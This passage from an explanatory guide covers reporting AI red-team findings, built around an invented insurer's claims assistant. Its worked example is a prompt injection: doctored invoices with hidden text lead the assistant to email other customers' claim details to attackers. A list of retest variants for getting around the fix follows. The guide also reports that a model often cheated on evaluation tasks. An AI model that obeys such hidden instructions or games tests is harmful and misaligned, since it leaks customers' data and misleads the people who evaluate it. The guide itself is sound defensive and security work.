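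Public review can catch some of these errors. The Cloud Security Alliance invited comments on a draft of its *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1* until June 2025, asking reviewers to check whether the links were accurate and complete. The GenAI Security Crosswalk's maintainers promise a notice in the change log when a correction requires major work on a mapping file. The insurer should check that log before it reuses last year's codes.

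### Where OWASP and ATLAS do not match

Even an accurate crosswalk can't link things that only one framework contains. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) looked for such gaps by coding 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They used directed content analysis, which starts with a set of categories and looks for them in the material. The two frameworks overlapped substantially but unevenly, with three kinds of gaps.

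Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS case studies. Misinformation is probably one of them, since ATLAS records only attacks. A risk that rarely appears may still be common, because the case studies include only what somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish.

Other gaps involved vulnerabilities specific to one modality, or type of data, such as text, images or sound. The OWASP list concerns applications built on language models, while ATLAS also covers systems such as malware detectors. If the insurer later adds a separate model that estimates repair costs from photographs, ticking all ten items on the OWASP list will provide little information about that model.

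The OWASP list also omits attackers' preparation, because it covers risks in the application. In the invoice attack, for example, ATLAS records a step called LLM Prompt Crafting that no OWASP category describes. A report that uses both frameworks will have fewer gaps than one that uses either alone, but the study compared the frameworks with each other and did not measure how well red teams test the categories they share.

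### Automatic mapping in commercial reports

Some testing companies now use software to add the codes. Gautam writes that HackerOne's software maps every accepted finding to several frameworks, including ATLAS and the NIST AI RMF, and includes the result in the client's report. This saves work and could make the codes more consistent across clients. Gautam states that the mapping is not a certification and does not guarantee compliance, but gives no figures on how often the codes are right. The article also names the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, so a client should check which edition its report uses.

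The software maps accepted findings, so failed attacks do not appear in the mapping. Gautam also observes that compliance staff often map controls to systems that nobody has attacked, which produces codes that are not based on any test.

Language models can also do the mapping, but a small trial shows that a control's wording can mislead them. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) had a model sort 20 controls by what each one does to reduce risk. The model agreed closely with a human expert (kappa 0.847) and invented no categories. But it could distinguish only three of eight pairs of controls that had similar wording and different functions. Rewording a control without changing its meaning changed the model's answer about one time in five.

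The model confused controls that assess a threat with controls that resist it. This is a serious weakness for red team reports because statements like "we tested for prompt injection" and "the filter blocks prompt injection" are worded similarly. The trial was small and used only one human expert, so the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere.

Choosing among hundreds of techniques appears to be harder. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy asked language models to assign ATT&CK techniques to software flaws, agreement with expert labels was only about 0.39. The two tests used different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Assigning ATLAS codes is probably more like the ATT&CK task, since ATLAS is also a long catalogue. The claims team could let a model suggest codes, but a person should check each one against the log.

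### Rules for an honest mapping

Each code should be listed with its framework version, the reason for the match and the mapper's confidence. The invented team defines "high" confidence as two people choosing the same code independently, "medium" as agreement after discussion, and "low" as a nearest match or an inference. These levels apply only to the choice of code, because nobody doubts that the file leaked.

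| Code and version | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, list version 1.0 | The model acted on hidden text in 60 of 200 attempts | High |
| AML.T0051.001 Indirect, ATLAS 2026.07 | The instruction arrived inside a document; one mapper first chose Triggered | Medium |
| AML.T0048.003 User Harm, ATLAS 2026.07 | A leak would harm a real customer, but these records were fictitious | Low |
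| MEASURE 2.7, AI RMF 1.0 | The team attacked the assistant and logged the results, but did not test availability | High, for partial evidence |

The report should name the person who checked the codes and label any unchecked ones "unreviewed". The Art of Service, which sells crosswalks, describes a similar rule for one of its products in *Cross-Framework Mapping*. It withholds the coverage figure until someone has reviewed and signed off the links, because "reporting an unreviewed number would be worse than reporting none".

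Tests and findings need separate columns. The coverage table, organized by the assistant's components, is still the main record of what the team tested. The table below sorts the work from the same fictional example by OWASP category and adds the later test on flood cover.

| Category, 2026 edition | Tests | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 500 emails with hidden text, all English PDFs; altered notes on one type of claim | CA-01 |
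| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Search for leaked names in all outgoing test mail | Consequence of CA-01; inferred for CA-02 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Direct calls to the lookup and email tools | CA-02; contributes to CA-01 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | None; no authority to test the supplier | Unknown |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | One altered document in the policy library | None found |
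| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | None; a flood of requests could affect other customers | Unknown |
| LLM07 Misinformation | 300 questions about flood damage | Wrong answers in 6 replies |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | None; overlooked in planning | Unknown |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | Unknown |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | None | Unknown |

If the table had only the findings column, with blanks instead of "unknown", LLM05 would look the same as the five categories that nobody tested. The insurer can also use the tests column to decide what to commission next. Testers could try LLM08, LLM09 and LLM10 on the existing test copy, but they would need the supplier's agreement to test LLM04 and LLM06.

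## Who receives the report, and what happens afterwards?

Each reader needs different parts of the report because each has a different decision to make. The five categories that nobody tested matter to the person who sets next year's testing budget, but they are of little use to the engineer who has to change the email tool this week.

| Reader | Decision | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Whether to keep the assistant running, and what to pay for | One page with the main finding, its certainty, the repair and the untested areas |
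| Engineers | What to change | Full findings, logs and attack files |
| Compliance staff | Whether the insurer has met its duties | Dates, signatures, framework codes, and the owner and status of each finding |
| Customers | Whether they need to protect themselves | A direct notice if their data leaked; otherwise the public version |
| Regulators | Whether the insurer acted properly | The full report on request, and a dated record of the insurer's decisions |

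A criminal could have sent a doctored invoice to the live assistant before the test began, so the insurer should search its outgoing mail for claim details sent to addresses that aren't in the customer's record. If it finds any, it has a data breach to deal with and should inform the affected customers by letter.

### An executive summary

Many executives will read only the first page. For the invented claims assistant, it could read:

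> From 5 to 23 October 2026, we tested a copy of the claims assistant. Anyone with an email account can use a doctored invoice to obtain someone else's claim details. Our most effective invoice worked in 12 of 200 attempts (6%, 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 10.2%). A criminal who sent 20 copies would have about a 71% chance of at least one leak. We rate this finding critical. All the customers in the test were fictitious. We do not know whether anyone has used this method on the live assistant, and the insurer is searching its mail logs to find out. Since 8 October, the live assistant has been able to email only addresses in the customer's record. We have not yet tested this measure, and it delays replies to garages and doctors. The insurer needs to decide by 6 November whether to pay for staff to approve emails to other addresses. We did not test scanned documents, attacks in other languages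 or whether staff would notice a leak.

A summary can mislead even when it uses the same results. For example, the claim "Criminals can steal every customer's file" presents an inference as something the testers saw. "The filter stopped 94% of attacks" is reassuring but unfounded, because nobody has established what stopped the other 188 emails.

If the main figure depends on a debatable choice, the summary should give the result under each option. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated on the test tasks, so the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's summary gave both figures and warned that neither was a robust measurement.

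### Three versions

The full report goes to the people responsible for the assistant and to the board committee that oversees risk. The committee should receive it directly, because the manager whose system failed has a reason to understate the findings.

Only named engineers and retesters receive the restricted appendix with the attack files and logs, and the insurer records who has a copy.

A public version can omit attack wordings, filter rules and staff names. It should still give the test date, the scope, the main result, the status of the repair and the limitations. The limitations need careful wording, because a criminal who reads that scans were not tested could try them next. The insurer could call them "some types of attachment" until it has tested them.

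The public version of a report can omit uncertainty stated in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Before the insurer releases the public version, one of the claims testers should therefore compare it with the full report.

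### Who may edit or delay the report

The insurer pays for the test and will want to see a draft. It should be able to correct a wrong version number, ask the testers to remove details that would help a criminal, and add a reply to a finding, but not delete a finding or lower its severity rating. Readers can't tell which of these happened unless the testers say so in the report.

AI developers and outside evaluators had to settle similar questions in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators would examine the material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's staff publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives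 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their own accounts of the terms.

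| Evaluation | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information | That OpenAI had these rights, and that its review changed no conclusions |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | Its findings, without a veto |
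| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence | How the conditions limited its work |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff, decides on access, can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also cover what employees tell its evaluators. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

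Even when evaluators control their conclusions, outsiders may not be able to check them. In November, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Brinsa, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify but said the omitted details could help other developers move faster.

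METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to improve them. The argument is weaker for the claims assistant, because testers can check directly whether an email with a customer's details arrived. An outside reader can learn a good deal from the method and the counts without seeing the invoice.

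Restrictions on access can also affect a report before it is written. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

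A short statement near the front of the claims report can cover all this:

> The insurer paid for this test, agreed the scope with us and excluded its claims handlers. It read a draft on 30 October and asked for three changes. We corrected a version number and removed an employee's name, but declined to lower the rating of CA-01. None of the removed material affects our conclusions. The insurer may delay the public version until 31 January 2027 at the latest.

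A statement about redactions is useful even when the client removed nothing, because without one readers can't tell whether there were no redactions or the testers were not allowed to mention them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a one-sentence version, which METR repeated when it published the executive summary separately. Transluce plans to use AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

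### What published reports leave out

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers released in early 2026, examined public information about 30 AI agents and found that most of their developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Some may have run good tests and kept the results private, so the index measures disclosure rather than safety. Customers still can't use unpublished results to compare agents.

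Other reports give results without enough detail to interpret them. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow STREAM explain how the test relates to a real threat, how they scored the answers, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same test.

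The standard is too specialised for the claims report to adopt in full, but most of its questions still apply. The claims report can explain how the invoice relates to a real threat and how the testers scored each attempt. It can't establish whether the assistant is worse than the staff it helps, because nobody knows how often a claims handler would send a file to a stranger who asked for it.

### Telling the supplier

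CA-01 has causes at two companies. The insurer gave the email tool too much freedom, and the supplier trained a model that follows instructions in the text of an invoice. The supplier needs to know about the model's flaw because its other customers may be affected too.

Before contacting the supplier, the testers should try the attack on the model without the insurer's system prompt. If it still works, the supplier can reproduce it without access to the insurer's system. The notice should include the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. The attack file should be encrypted and sent separately. The testers' contract should state who sends the notice, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent the testers from telling anyone but the insurer.

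Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. That works better for a faulty file converter, which the vendor can patch, than for a language model, which the supplier can make less likely to follow hidden instructions but probably can't guarantee will never follow one. The insurer could instead set a deadline for a reply and ask for notice of any model update meant to address the attack. It should restrict its own email tool without waiting for that update.

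### Repair and retest

Every finding needs an owner who can change the system, a deadline, and someone with the authority to accept whatever risk remains. All entries in this record for CA-01 are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims systems |
| Temporary measure | From 8 October, email only to addresses in the customer's record |
| Repair | A claims handler approves each email to any other address |
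| Deadline | 20 November 2026 |
| Retest | 23 to 27 November, with the original invoice and new variants |
| Residual risk | A handler may approve a malicious email |
| Accepted by | Head of claims, until 29 January 2027, when the repair of CA-02 is due |

The acceptance has an end date because the insurer still has to repair the lookup tool, which takes longer. The repaired tool must check who is asking, and it can't rely on the sender's address on an email because criminals can forge it.

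Testers should begin the retest with the approval step switched off. If the original invoice no longer causes a leak, something else has changed, perhaps the supplier's model, and later failed attacks would be weak evidence that the repair works. If it still causes a leak, the testers switch the approval step on and send the invoice 200 times. Even with no leaks, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so they should also call the email tool directly with unfamiliar addresses. The approval rule is ordinary software and should hold every one of these messages.

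The variants should attack the repair as well as the wording of the old invoice. The testers could:

- write the instruction in black text or plant it in a case note
- use an address that differs by one letter from a real garage's
- ask staff to add the attacker's address to the customer's record before sending the invoice
- make the outgoing email look so routine that a handler approves it.

The last of these requires the insurer to lift its ban on deceiving claims handlers. Suppose it agrees, the testers mix 40 malicious emails into the handlers' ordinary queue, and the handlers approve 4, or 10%. If the model still produces such an email 6% of the time, the leak rate falls to 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.6%. A criminal who sends 20 invoices then has an 11% chance of at least one leak, down from 71%.

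That moves the finding from critical to high in the insurer's risk matrix, just above the 10% threshold for medium. Forty decisions are too few to confirm that rating, because the handlers' true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, which would put the criminal's chance between about 5% and 24%.

The testers should also measure how the repair affects ordinary work. If handlers have to approve 300 harmless emails a day, they may soon approve everything without reading it, and the 10% figure will be out of date. The report can then mark CA-01 as "repaired and retested, with residual risk accepted" rather than "closed", which would suggest that nobody needs to look at it again.

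### Which laws ask for red team records

The most direct duty comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must describe their internal or external adversarial tests in detail in their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Its signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model and publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

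This duty could apply to the insurer's model supplier but not to the insurer, which only builds on the model. The Act also does not entitle the insurer to the supplier's test results, because suppliers do not have to include adversarial testing in the information they must give such companies. The insurer has to ask for the results in its contract.

The position would change if the insurer used an AI system to assess risk or set prices for people's life or health insurance. The Act lists that use as high-risk, and a high-risk system's technical documentation must include test logs and test reports signed and dated by the responsible people.

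US state laws more often reward testing than require it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovered its own violation through testing, including red teaming. It also has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. For a similar defence, Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required a company to find the violation, for example through red teaming, cure it, and also follow the NIST framework or a comparable one. Colorado has since postponed the law and debated replacing it, so lawyers should check which text applies.

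California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

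A report can also be used against the company that commissioned it. If the insurer learned of the leak by phone on 7 October and did nothing until spring, a customer's lawyer would want the dated record of the call.

### Choosing the next testers

The original team is a good choice for the retest because it knows the assistant and can repeat its attacks quickly. In the next full test, a new team may notice what the first one overlooked. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a firm can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

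OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* addresses this problem with lists of green and red flags. The criteria cover simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. The claims assistant counts as advanced. The insurer could turn the main topics into questions for bidders (the questions and answers are invented).

| Topic in the criteria | Question for the bidder | Worrying answer |
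|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat models | Who would attack our assistant, and how? | A list of jailbreaks, with no mention of the mailbox |
| Rigour of the evaluation | How will you decide that an attack worked? | "Our platform scores it automatically" |
| Quality of the tools | Can your software follow an attack from an email to a tool call? | It reads only the model's replies |
| Governance | Who will see our data, and when will you erase it? | The firm will decide after the test |

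A firm's answers to the first and third questions also show whether it would test the whole assistant or only the model. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, drew the same distinction in October, EconoTimes reports.

The insurer should check bidders' independence. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and the insurer should ask the same of bidders. It should also ask whether they sell the filter or monitoring software that their report might recommend. A firm that sells such software could still test well, but readers of its report should know that it sells it.
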